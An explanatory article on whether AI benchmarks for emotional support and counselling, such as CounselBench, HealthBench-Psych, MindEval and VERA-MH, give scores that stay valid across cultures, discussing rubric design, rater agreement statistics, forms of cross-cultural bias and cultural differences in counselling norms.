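# Cross-cultural validity of AI benchmarks for emotional support and counselling quality

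## What counselling benchmarks measure and what makes a score valid across cultures

A counselling benchmark is a fixed set of scenarios and a scoring method that researchers use to compare how well AI systems give emotional support or counselling. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that millions of people now turn to them for psychological support. These people write in many languages and have different ideas of what good help is, but a benchmark's scenarios, criteria and raters usually come from one or two places. Cross-cultural validity is the degree to which the same score supports the same conclusion about quality in different cultures, and any part of the benchmark can weaken it.

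### From one message to a ranking

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from CounselChat, a public forum where people post anonymously and licensed therapists answer. The researchers picked five well-received questions from each of 20 topics, including depression, parenting and grief. They sent every question to GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced, and put the three replies next to the forum's most upvoted answer from a therapist.

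The rubric is the set of written criteria and score descriptions that raters apply to a reply. This one has six dimensions. Raters score overall quality, empathy, specificity and toxicity from 1 to 5, and factual consistency from 1 to 4. For medical advice, they mark only whether the reply contains guidance that should come from a licensed professional. One hundred mental health practitioners from across the US rated the replies. Each read five questions with four replies per question, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. Five practitioners rated each reply.

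Suppose a reply to a question about grief gets 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3 for overall quality. Its score is 4.0. The researchers averaged the ratings within each question and then across the 100 questions, so each final number for overall quality rests on 500 ratings. Llama 3.3 came out at 4.29, GPT-4 at 3.28, Gemini at 3.26 and the therapists at 2.60. Sort those numbers and you have the ranking. (The therapists' answers were informal forum posts, so their last place says little about therapy.)

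Expert time is expensive, so many benchmarks add an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's replies against the rubric. Li and colleagues had nine models score the same replies on the same criteria as the practitioners. Most scored more generously than the practitioners, and all nine rated Gemini above GPT-4 on overall quality. The practitioners had rated GPT-4 higher, but only by 0.02 of a point, so the reversal is minor. The toxicity scores are more worrying, because every AI judge gave every reply the lowest possible toxicity rating, even where practitioners had flagged harmful or inappropriate content.

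Other benchmarks change some of these steps. *EMPATH*, by Chacón Sartori (2026), replaces the fixed message with a second model that plays a user in distress over several turns, and an AI judge scores the whole transcript. In *HEART* (2026), raters compare two replies to the same conversation. Human and AI preferences match on about 80% of pairs, roughly as often as humans agree with one another.

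### Support, counselling and crisis safety

Emotional support is the kind of comfort an attentive friend might give, and *HEART* roughly covers this with dimensions such as attunement and empathic responsiveness. Counselling adds professional technique and limits, which is why the rubric above includes a criterion on medical advice. Crisis safety is narrower and more urgent, and concerns whether the system detects that someone may be about to harm themselves and responds properly. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers only high-risk conversations. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) covers none of the three directly, because it draws on the US National Counselor Examination and so tests knowledge of counselling, which a model can have and still reply badly to a frightened person.

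A model with a respectable average across several of these abilities in Spanish could still be failing at the one that matters most. Chacón Sartori scores crisis handling, therapeutic quality, emotional safety, cultural adaptation and conversational integrity separately, using 19 metrics on a ten-point scale. Three frontier models ended up within 0.74 points of each other overall but differed by as much as six points on single metrics. Those single-metric gaps call for some caution because each came from one conversation per model, and in a separate test with identical re-runs even the steadiest model's scores on a crisis metric ranged from 2 to 10.

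### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validation should focus on the inferences people draw from a score rather than on the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies his theory to the scoring of machine-written text. Llama's score of 4.29, for example, is decent evidence that US practitioners thought well of its one-off written replies to popular forum questions, but weak evidence that it would help a grieving person over several weeks. The evidence is weaker still if that person lives in Jakarta and writes in Indonesian.

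*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this into a procedure in which researchers first state the intended inference and then list the conditions under which it holds. More theoretical inferences require more conditions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish the background concept (for empathy, everything people mean by the word), the systematized concept (one explicit definition), the instrument (a five-point question) and the measurement (the 4 that one practitioner gave one reply). They point out that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Skipping the explicit definition is awkward for cross-cultural work, because that definition determines whose idea of empathy the benchmark will use.

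Invented scores can show how much may need to be true for a conclusion to hold. Suppose model A averages 4.2 in English and 3.7 in Korean, while model B averages 3.8 in English and 3.3 in Korean.

The modest conclusion is that model A beats model B in English. This is valid only if the rubric captures quality for the English-speaking users concerned and the raters treat both models alike. The raters can be strict, as long as they are equally strict with both.

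A stronger conclusion is that the models rank the same in English and Korean. It requires that both sets of scores measure the same quality and that nothing in the Korean version favours one model over the other. A uniformly stricter Korean panel would not undermine this conclusion.

The conclusion that A is worse in Korean than in English is the hardest to justify. It rests entirely on the half-point drop, which would also appear if the replies were equally good but the Korean panel marked everything half a point lower. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment* (van de Vijver and Tanzer, 1997) compares this situation to measuring temperature in Celsius and Kelvin. A degree is the same size on both scales, so a rise of ten degrees means the same thing on either. But the zero points are 273 degrees apart, and raw readings cannot be compared until someone corrects for the offset.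 The paper adds that the size of the offset is rarely known in cross-cultural studies. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) therefore allows direct comparison of averages between cultures only when the scales share both unit and origin, which statisticians check with tests of measurement invariance.

These psychologists were thinking of people who take tests. In a benchmark, the model takes the test, and culture enters through the user in the scenario, the rubric and the raters. The same logic applies, but the comparison holds the quality of the reply constant instead of the person's level of anxiety.

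### Construct, method and item bias

Van de Vijver and his co-authors use "bias" for any systematic disturbance that stops scores from being comparable, and they sort bias by where it arises. Whether an instrument is biased depends on which groups are being compared. In van de Vijver and Tanzer's example, an instrument can be biased in a comparison of Germans and Japanese but unbiased in a comparison of Germans and Danes.

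Construct bias occurs when the quality being measured does not consist of the same things in both cultures. He and van de Vijver illustrate it with filial piety, the virtue of being a good son or daughter. In most cultures it involves respecting, caring for and loving one's parents, and in Chinese culture it also includes obedience and unlimited responsibility for them. In counselling, a user might have a job offer abroad and a sick mother at home. A rubric that equates good counselling with clarifying the user's own wishes gives full marks to a reply that does this well. If good counselling where the user lives also means working through what she owes her mother, the reply is incomplete but still gets full marks, because the rubric has no criterion for the missing part.

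Method bias comes from how a measurement is done. Recruitment can cause it. If licensed clinicians rate the English replies and psychology students rate the Korean ones, the panels differ in training as well as culture. Another source is response style, a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way regardless of what is being rated. Van de Vijver and Tanzer cite a 1989 study by Hui and Triandis in which Hispanic respondents chose the ends of a five-point scale more often than White Americans did, a difference that did not appear on a ten-point scale. In a counselling benchmark, two panels might think equally highly of a reply, but one gives it a 5 and the other a 4 because it reserves 5 for extraordinary replies. Good replies would then score lower with the second panel, even if their quality were the same.

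Item bias affects a single scenario or criterion while the rest of the instrument works. An item is biased when cases equal on the overall quality do not have the same expected score on that item. For example, if a crisis criterion requires the reply to mention 988, the US crisis line, a reply that correctly directs a user in Mexico to Línea de la Vida would fail. The rubrics of Chacón Sartori therefore call for services that fit the user's locale. Wording can also cause item bias. Expressions such as "distress" and "I feel blue" may lack an equivalent in another language (He and van de Vijver), so the user in a translated scenario can sound better or worse off than in the original.

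How much harm a bias does depends on the conclusion drawn from the scores. If a panel marks every Korean response down by the same amount, the scores can't support the claim that a model is worse in Korean, but the ranking of models doesn't change. One faulty crisis criterion can change the ranking too, if only some of the models mention hotlines. Construct bias is the hardest to repair because even if the ranking is the same in both languages, it may reflect a different quality in each.

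### Language, country and culture

Benchmark studies often vary one of language, country and culture and draw conclusions about another. Language is what the user writes in. Country determines practical matters, such as which crisis line the user can call. Culture is the set of shared expectations people bring, including what to tell a stranger and how a helper should respond.

People in the same country can belong to different cultures. Van de Vijver (2015), in *Cross-Cultural Research Methods in Psychology*, describes cross-cultural studies as involving people from different countries, different ethnic groups, or both. Researchers built two versions of a test of thinking skills for South African children, one with content from Afrikaans culture and one with content from Tswana culture, and each group did better on its own version (He and van de Vijver). The Hispanic and White Americans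 who had different rating habits also lived in the same country. Chacón Sartori's simulated Mexican users include indigenous people, rural people and people who have been deported, and a single "Mexican" standard of good support may not suit them.

If scores fall when a researcher translates English scenarios into Spanish, the model may write worse Spanish than English, the translation may have made the user's message stilted, or the AI judge may read Spanish less well. The user in the scenario still has the same American family, school and insurer, so the experiment tests language, and calling the result "cultural" would overstate it. *Translating Tests* makes a similar point about instruments, that producing one suited to another cultural group almost always takes more work than a literal translation. Using country as a stand-in for culture causes a different problem. Raters recruited in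 India through an English-language freelance site may have more in common with their clients abroad than with a farmer in Bihar.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Studies support their human ratings by reporting inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters score the same replies. Several statistics measure this, and they can give very different results for the same ratings. Here are two raters' scores for four replies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

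| Reply | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Here it is a perfect 1.0, even though B is always one point above A.

A and B never give the same score, so their observed agreement is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Given how often A and B use each score, they would agree 19% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or −0.23. Basic kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5, which is harsh for a rating scale. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses.

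Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe the intraclass correlation (ICC) as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Here, the variance of interest is the real spread between replies. Two versions of the ICC differ in whether they count a constant difference between raters as unwanted variance. The consistency version ignores that difference and gives 1.0 for the table. The absolute-agreement version includes it, so with a variance of 1.67 between replies and 0.5 between raters, the ICC is 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic bias. An "ICC = 0.9" reported without its version is therefore not very informative. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for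 Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the statistic and want authors to state which one they used.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between scores for the same reply and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if scores were unrelated to the replies. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that it works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which suits benchmarks where each expert sees only a few items. With squared distances between scores, observed disagreement in the table is 1 and expected disagreement is 3.43, so alpha is 0.71. The ordinal version, which uses only the order of the scores, gives 0.73.

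Li and colleagues report ordinal alphas between 0.72 and 0.83, averaged over questions with four replies each, and describe this as high agreement. But two raters can produce alphas in this range even if one is stricter than the other and they never give the same score, provided that the replies differ enough in quality. Nothing suggests that the practitioners in this study were split into strict and lenient raters.

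The right statistic again depends on the conclusion being drawn. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, which covers a different kind of rating, consistency between raters is enough to identify the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but any use of the absolute scores requires absolute agreement. The three AI judges that Flathers and colleagues used ranked 20 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.92. That supports the ranking, as far as these judges can be trusted, but doesn't show whether a given score is too high. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, an AI judge scored one model's dialogues between 4.97 and 5 on all seven criteria, while human raters scored them between 3.87 and 4.57.

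Agreement within each panel also doesn't show whether two panels score to the same standard. An English-speaking panel and a Korean panel could each reach an alpha of 0.9 even if one scored equally good replies half a point lower than the other. Neither panel has scored the other's replies, so at least some raters would have to score replies from both sets to detect the difference.

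## Whose scenarios, criteria and experts the main benchmarks use

When no panel has scored replies from both settings, the best clue to how well a benchmark's scores transfer between them is who wrote the scenarios, whose idea of good counselling shaped the criteria, and where the experts work. These facts don't settle the question, because a rubric written in Boston may work well in Seoul, and experts from dozens of countries can still produce a benchmark whose scenarios all describe American problems.

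Several of the main benchmarks come from companies with a stake in the results. OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of general health advice, in May 2025 and MentalHealthBench in September 2026. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Pombal explains in *Inside MindEval* that Sword Health was developing its own mental health models and had no good way to measure them. Spring Health (2026), a mental health company, runs VERA-MH. K-Bench, by Vowels and colleagues, received funding from a British research network and from Kivira Health, and some of its authors are affiliated with Kivira Health.

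The other three have closer ties to academia. Li and colleagues at the University of Southern California made CounselBench, and Flathers and colleagues at a Boston hospital selected HealthBench-Psych from HealthBench. CARE-Bench comes from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese technology company iFLYTEK.

The table shows the origins of all eight benchmarks. For MentalHealthBench, everything except the number of experts comes from *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a brief that the Chinese news site DoNews labels as machine-generated, so those figures are provisional.

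| Benchmark | Scenarios | Basis of the criteria | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounselBench | 100 English questions from the CounselChat forum, all from before 2022 | Clinical psychology literature and expert consultation | 100 licensed or trained practitioners in the US |
| HealthBench | 5,000 synthetic health conversations | A separate physician-written rubric for each conversation | 262 physicians practising across 60 countries |
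| HealthBench-Psych | 610 of HealthBench's conversations | HealthBench's rubrics, unchanged | Three clinicians on the Boston study team, who chose the conversations |
| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages | 5,262 weighted criteria | More than 80 licensed experts from 22 countries |
| MindEval | Conversations with simulated patients | Supervision guidelines of the American Psychological Association | PhD-level licensed clinical psychologists |
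| VERA-MH | Conversations with simulated users, centred on suicide risk | Best practice for human clinicians | Clinicians |
| K-Bench | Simulated high-risk conversations of up to 20 turns | A clinical rubric, with input from a stakeholder panel | Six clinical raters |
| CARE-Bench | Conversations with simulated clients | Established psychological scales | Psychologists |

### Real questions and simulated users

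CounselBench has the advantage of using questions written by real people, though the writers' anonymity makes it hard to say where they lived. Li and colleagues ranked the forum's topics by number of questions and took the top 20, leaving out intimacy, LGBTQ issues, human sexuality, spirituality and religion because these would have needed extensive manual review. One of the researchers then reviewed the chosen questions and replaced any about religious beliefs or sexual content, along with others that might cause controversy or discomfort.

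That is an understandable way to protect raters and save time, but it also removes many of the questions on which counsellors from different cultures seem most likely to disagree. If a panel in Cairo rated the remaining replies just as the US panel did, the agreement would be encouraging for questions about anxiety or self-esteem. It would be little evidence that the panels would also agree on replies to a user whose family has rejected him for leaving their religion.

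For some of the remaining topics, the right answer can depend on the country. These topics are legal and regulatory matters, professional ethics and counselling fundamentals, which together supply 15 of the 100 questions. An American rater might, for example, mark down a reply about what a therapist must keep confidential even though it would be correct in Germany.

HealthBench covers many languages but does not label conversations by medical specialty, so Flathers and colleagues had to find the mental health conversations themselves. They used a language model to sort all 5,000 conversations based only on the user's messages. Three clinicians then reviewed the conversations the model had marked as relevant or borderline, mixed with 150 it had rejected, without knowing which were which, and decided by majority vote. The clinicians restored 9 of the 150 rejected conversations (6%). This exceeded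 the team's 5% limit, so they ran another search, which added 14 conversations.

The sorting rules excluded questions about physical symptoms that mentioned a psychiatric term only incidentally. This is reasonable for a health benchmark, but idioms of distress (a culture's customary ways of expressing suffering) are often physical. Someone who writes about a weight on the chest, for example, may be describing grief. The clinicians saw the ambiguous cases, but they were English speakers who judged 123 non-English conversations with the help of machine translations, which can easily lose this kind of meaning. The team estimates that roughly 6% of the rejected conversations had some mental health content by a liberal standard. It is unknown whether the screen missed more of it in Hindi than in English.

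The selection also covers more than counselling. Its largest category is perinatal mental health, with 112 conversations, followed by anxiety with 84 and psychiatric medication with 69. Only 19 concern suicidality or self-harm. Some messages come from clinicians asking about patient care. A model could therefore do well partly by giving accurate information about antidepressants in pregnancy, which is a different skill from comforting someone.

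The published HealthBench-Psych leaderboard gives each model one average across all languages. The team has released the individual grades, so anyone could split them by language, but the samples for languages other than English would be tiny. With a dozen conversations in a language, a model's score would be uncertain by about ±0.14, judging by the intervals the team reports for a harder subset of 119. On the full set, only 0.075 separates the first model from the tenth. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how models perform in any one language other than English.

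In the remaining benchmarks, a language model usually plays the user. *MindEval* (2025) gives this model a patient profile with demographics, a personality, a backstory and a goal for the conversation. Another model plays the clinician, and an AI judge scores the exchange. VERA-MH also uses personas. The CARE-Bench paper criticises earlier work for unprofessional client simulation.

Researchers can easily add simulated patients from new places by editing a profile, for example by changing a patient's home from Chicago to Lagos, but the profile doesn't determine how the patient talks. If the model playing the patient learned mostly from American descriptions of therapy, the patient from Lagos may disclose her feelings to a stranger in her second message, as an American patient in a textbook would. A good score then shows only that the clinician model can counsel this simulated patient. Before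 the score could count as evidence about real patients in Lagos, someone who knows how people there ask for help would have to check the transcripts.

### General rubrics and criteria for single conversations

CounselBench applies the same six criteria to every question, while HealthBench, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), has a custom rubric for each conversation. An AI judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. If three criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a reply meets the first two, it scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

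This design could suit cross-cultural work, because the author of a rubric can write criteria for the user's actual circumstances, including the right crisis line. It also increases the effect of each mistake on the score. If the 5-point criterion in the example required something inappropriate where the user lives, the best possible reply would score 0.5. Going by DoNews's figures, MentalHealthBench averages just over four criteria per conversation, so a single unsuitable one could lower a good reply's score by about a quarter. A general rubric avoids this risk by leaving more to the raters' judgement, so its scores depend more on who the raters are.

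The medical advice criterion in CounselBench shows how a professional norm affects a score. Blinded raters flagged 17% of the forum answers from human therapists for advice that only a licensed professional should give, a higher rate than for any of the three models. Yet the forum had verified those therapists, and the models had instructions to answer as a professional therapist. So the criterion seems to reflect what US practitioners consider appropriate in a short online reply to a stranger, more than whether the writer is qualified to give the advice. Practitioners in other countries may judge this differently.

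Li and colleagues built another test on the same norms. Ten of the practitioners wrote 120 questions to provoke six kinds of failure seen in the first round, including recommending medication, suggesting therapy techniques and guessing at symptoms. Nine models answered, and five other practitioners checked each reply for the failure its question targeted. GPT-5 suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of its replies to the questions targeting that failure, and recommended medication in 47% of its replies to the medication questions.

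The medication result looks bad almost anywhere, but the result on therapy techniques is harder to interpret. US practitioners objected to models suggesting even mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, arguing that a professional needs to tailor and oversee these methods. That standard is fair for a user who can see a therapist soon, but in a district without any therapists, a simple mindfulness exercise might be the most useful part of the reply, and local clinicians might well prefer it to a recommendation to seek professional help. The study has no ratings from such clinicians, so we don't know whether they would agree with the US practitioners.

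MindEval bases its criteria on the supervision guidelines of one American national association. There are five criteria, each scored from 1 to 6, including clinical accuracy and competence and ethical and professional conduct. The guidelines are a sensible source for judging a model in the clinician's role because they describe how senior psychologists should train and assess junior ones. Many of the resulting demands, such as not giving false information, should carry over easily to other cultures. Ethical and professional conduct is less certain to do so, since part of it depends on local law and on what people expect from a professional relationship. Pombal introduces the benchmark by citing the more than one billion people worldwide who live with mental health conditions. An American guideline may serve many of them, but showing this would require evidence about those people.

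A 2026 multilingual study of emotional validation, which means showing people that their feelings make sense, draws its rubric from two frameworks that clinicians learn for difficult conversations. NURSE stands for naming the emotion, understanding, respecting, supporting and exploring. OARS stands for open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries, and comes from motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change their behaviour. Both frameworks emphasise talking about the person's experience. A reply that helps a widow work out who can stay with her this week but barely mentions her sadness would score poorly on naming and exploring. Using such a rubric in several languages can show whether models produce the recommended responses in each language, but not whether speakers of those languages feel better supported by those responses.

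CARE-Bench draws on psychological scales, and a scale that works in its original language still needs testing in each new language. This applies both to a Chinese benchmark that uses Western scales and to an American benchmark in translation.

VERA-MH is narrower and tests whether a chatbot is safe rather than whether it helps. Its developers first restricted it to suicidal thoughts so that they could set clear expectations for that risk. Clinicians from different countries may agree more easily on a minimum, such as noticing that a user is in danger, than on everything good counselling requires, though the right referral still depends on local services.

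The benchmark is expanding to topics where local circumstances matter more. On 25 September 2026, Spring Health opened a rubric on harm from others for public comment. K-Bench already includes domestic violence, along with suicidality, self-harm and substance misuse. When a user says that her husband hits her, safe advice depends on whether there is a shelter nearby, how the police treat such reports and what happens to the children if she leaves. The public consultation lets clinicians abroad point out where the criteria assume American circumstances, but only if they hear about it and take part.

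### What the experts actually did

The benchmarks' expert counts are hard to compare because the experts did different work, and "developed with licensed experts" could refer to any of it. In CounselBench, 100 practitioners rated the replies. In HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria, which an AI judge applies. In HealthBench-Psych, clinicians only decided which conversations were about mental health, and three AI judges did all the scoring.

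HealthBench has the most international panel. Its 262 physicians span 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. An even split would give each of the panel's 60 countries about four physicians and each specialty about ten. Ten psychiatrists can't represent 60 countries, though the panel may have had more or fewer.

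The number of countries also doesn't show which experts wrote criteria for which users. A Kenyan physician's criteria add some local knowledge to the benchmark if they were written for a conversation with a Kenyan user. If the user was in Ohio, they add a Kenyan view of American health care, which is useful but doesn't help interpret scores for Kenya. Even when expert and user come from the same country, one physician's criteria reflect that physician's opinion until colleagues from that country have reviewed them. The same caution applies to MentalHealthBench, where 80-odd experts from 22 countries would average fewer than four per country.

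CounselBench's panel, in contrast, comes entirely from the United States, and Li and colleagues describe it in unusual detail. They recruited the practitioners through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The panel included 25 licensed professional counsellors, 18 licensed clinical social workers, eight licensed marriage and family therapists, ten psychologists and one psychiatrist, and some held more than one credential. Eleven were still in training or under supervision. The researchers checked licence numbers for 34 practitioners and relied on professional profiles, directories and employment histories for the rest. Like the US profession, the panel was disproportionately white and female.

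The raters' experience and credentials matter for anyone who wants to repeat the study abroad. On 64 replies that practitioners of all experience levels had rated, those with one to three years of experience gave an average empathy score of 3.58, and those with more than ten years gave 2.97. Overall quality scores hardly differed. If a team in Brazil recruited mostly senior psychologists and found empathy scores 0.6 points below the American ones, it might conclude that Brazilians expect more warmth, but seniority alone could account for the gap. Matching the panel would also be difficult, because many countries have no close equivalent of a licensed professional counsellor.

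The HealthBench-Psych reviewers were a physician, a clinical social worker and a professional counsellor, all from the study team and the same hospital. Three such reviewers may be enough to sort conversations by topic, at least in English. In the main round of review, they agreed well on what counted as relevant, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79. Agreement fell to 0.49 in the smaller second round, mainly because one reviewer was more lenient, so even colleagues at one hospital can disagree about what counts as a mental health problem.

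In K-Bench, six clinicians rated the transcripts after training and calibration on the rubric. The partner organisations InsideOut and Tavistock Relationships contributed to the project, and the authors include people with lived experience of the problems concerned. Calibration is good practice because raters who interpret a criterion differently produce noisy scores, but in a cross-cultural study it can hide objections to the rubric itself. Suppose that a clinician from Pakistan initially thinks a reply should have involved the user's family, then learns in training that the rubric doesn't count this. Her later ratings will agree with her colleagues', and her objection won't appear in the data. A team that wants to find out whether a rubric suits another culture would do better to collect some ratings and comments before the training starts.

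### How far the authors generalise

Li and colleagues write that their panel reflects "a diverse and representative cross-section of real-world practice". That is a fair description for the US, although freelancers on Upwork may differ from other practitioners. Li and colleagues report no test with users or raters in another country and don't claim that their results hold there.

They suggest that other researchers can apply the six criteria and the rating procedure directly to future datasets. This should work for new questions from American users. For questions from Indonesian users, someone would first need to ask Indonesian counsellors whether the six criteria leave out anything important and whether "empathy" in translation means what the American raters took it to mean.

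Flathers and colleagues are more restrictive, warning that their scores measure how well replies follow a rubric on fixed conversations and that nobody should take them as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support, crisis response or clinical use. This rules out strong conclusions about users in the United States, let alone in India. They also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used HealthBench in their own reports on new models. Readers of those reports may never see the warning, and Flathers and colleagues point out that a strong overall result can make a model appear competent in psychiatry.

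Spring Health launched VERA-MH aiming to set an industry standard. A later reliability study found support for its automated scoring of suicide risk conversations, but the study used an earlier version of the benchmark, and the researchers left generalisability and robustness to future work. Until that work is done, a company in another country that adopts VERA-MH as a standard is assuming that it is suitable there.

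OpenAI presents MentalHealthBench as a correction to the field's focus on emergencies. Its conversations also cover everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. This improves the range of situations but doesn't by itself widen the range of cultures. A benchmark can include conflicts with a mother-in-law in 19 languages and still score responses in all of them on the assumption that the couple should set firmer boundaries. Whether MentalHealthBench does this depends on its individual criteria. The most useful check would be to have counsellors from several of the 22 countries review the criteria for users from their own country and record which ones they would remove or add.

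Dismissing a rubric from one country also requires evidence. Asking a user directly whether he is thinking about suicide may be as sound in Jakarta as in Los Angeles. Evidence to the contrary could include Indonesian clinicians consistently preferring replies that avoid the question. The changes a benchmark needs can also vary by country. CounselBench might need almost none for Canada but a new set of criteria for Indonesia.

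## How standards of good counselling differ between cultures

Construct bias enters a rubric through the choice of criteria, so anyone adapting a rubric for Indonesia has to check the criteria one by one to find out what needs to change. A rubric may omit part of what counts as good help in another culture, or give credit for something that makes no difference to users there. The most damaging criteria reward what local counsellors regard as a mistake, because better replies then get lower scores.

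Two cultures can differ in their average values without differing in what makes counselling good, because the same reply might still help people in both. The most convincing evidence of different standards would be that clients recover better when counselling fits their culture. Trials have tested this for whole therapies, but the evidence below on single criteria mostly concerns emotions, beliefs and expert opinion.

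### Naming and validating feelings

Naming a client's feeling ("you sound hurt") lets the client correct a misunderstanding, and validating the feeling shows her that she isn't foolish for having it. People who feel understood tend to say more. But the counsellor has to name the right feeling, and the same event can evoke different feelings in different cultures.

To build CEDAR, a benchmark from January 2026, Dai, Shen and colleagues (*Tears or Cheers?*, 2026) had a language model turn notes on customs and social norms into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone in it feels. Three models guessed the answers in seven languages, and the researchers discarded stories for which the guesses were the same in every language. They ended up with 1,166 text stories and 400 with an image. At least five native speakers of each language then chose from 14 emotions for every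 story, and the majority choice became the correct answer.

In one story, your mother tells you to give up your lessons to make time for cram school. English, Japanese and Spanish speakers mostly chose sadness, while Chinese speakers chose relief. A chatbot that answers "that must have been sad" would name a feeling the typical Chinese annotator didn't expect. In another story, you learn that a relative has had a child outside marriage. The majority answer was sympathy in English, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili but embarrassment in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, so the split isn't simply between West and East.

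Japanese speakers settled on embarrassment for 28% of the text stories, and English speakers for 14%. All 17 models tested named embarrassment less often than the native speakers did. The best model on the text stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the majority answer 58% of the time in English and 36% in Japanese. Newer models may do better.

CEDAR can't show how common these differences are, because the researchers kept stories on which they expected disagreement. Wording may also explain some of the gap. A model wrote the stories in English and translated them, and if the Japanese label covered shyness as well as embarrassment, that alone would raise the count. Still, the results are a good reason to have local raters judge whether a reply names the right emotion. A reply that asks how the user feels about the cram school is less risky than one that guesses.

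### Direct advice

Many counsellors avoid telling clients what to do because they know only part of the client's situation, the client has to live with the result, and people may be more likely to carry out a plan they came up with themselves. But a client who sees the counsellor as a teacher or a respected elder might take this restraint as a refusal to help.

Western schools of therapy also differ on whether counsellors should make suggestions. Therapists who use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) set exercises, such as gradually facing a feared situation. According to *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, meta-analyses have found only small, statistically insignificant differences in effectiveness between types of therapy. A rubric that deducts points for every suggestion may therefore reflect a school of counselling more than a culture.

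The closest AI experiment was about political discussion. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 people from the US and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk to the language model Llama about issues such as abortion and genetically modified crops. One version of the bot set out the pros and cons that people in a particular country see, a little like a counsellor who helps a client weigh options without picking one. Another stubbornly defended a single opinion. Participants answered questions about their own empathy towards people from other cultures before and after the chat.

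Among Americans, the balanced bot was associated with greater intercultural empathy only indirectly, through positive emotions during the chat and satisfaction with the bot. Latin Americans showed neither indirect effect. They were also more likely than Americans to tag the bot as disrespectful, whichever version they talked to. One Brazilian compared an answer about modified crops to a school exam essay.

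The difference between Americans and Latin Americans in positive emotions (0.038 against 0.013) could be chance, because the uncertainty around each estimate is large. The difference in satisfaction is clearer (0.053 against −0.001). The two groups also used different languages, so Llama's weaker command of Spanish and Portuguese could have contributed. The results also don't suggest that Latin Americans want a more directive bot, since they complained about the opinionated one as well. Still, a team testing only in the US would have concluded that the balanced design worked and missed the complaints.

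### Autonomy and family

Respect for autonomy protects clients from pressure by relatives or the counsellor. In a rubric, it usually means exploring what the user wants and leaving the decision to her. Many counsellors in any culture would accept leaving the decision to the user, but exploring what she wants is harder because some people can't say what they want without considering what their family needs.

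The following example, including the replies and rubrics, is invented. A 26-year-old woman has a place on a film-editing course in another city. Her father wants her to stay and take over the family bakery, and she hasn't slept properly for weeks.

Reply A: "You sound torn and exhausted. If nobody else had a view, what would you choose? Whatever you do, this is your decision."

Reply B: "You sound torn and exhausted. Is your father more worried about the bakery or about losing you? Perhaps an aunt he trusts could sit down with you both before you decide."

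| Criterion | Points in individual rubric | Points in family rubric | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the user's feelings | 2 | 2 | Both replies |
| Leaves the decision to the user | 2 | 2 | Both replies |
| Explores the user's own wishes | 4 | 0 | Reply A |
| Avoids proposing a solution | 2 | 0 | Reply A |
| Explores the father's concerns | 0 | 4 | Reply B |
| Suggests a practical next step | 0 | 2 | Reply B |
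| **Total for Reply A** | **10** | **4** | |
| **Total for Reply B** | **4** | **10** | |

The rubrics share two criteria and still rank the replies in opposite order, even if raters apply each rubric with perfect agreement.

A reply that asked about both her wishes and her father's worries, and then suggested involving the aunt, would get 8 points on the individual rubric and 10 on the family rubric. Much of the conflict therefore comes from rubrics that credit only one side of the problem. The remaining conflict is a real disagreement about whether a counsellor should propose anything.

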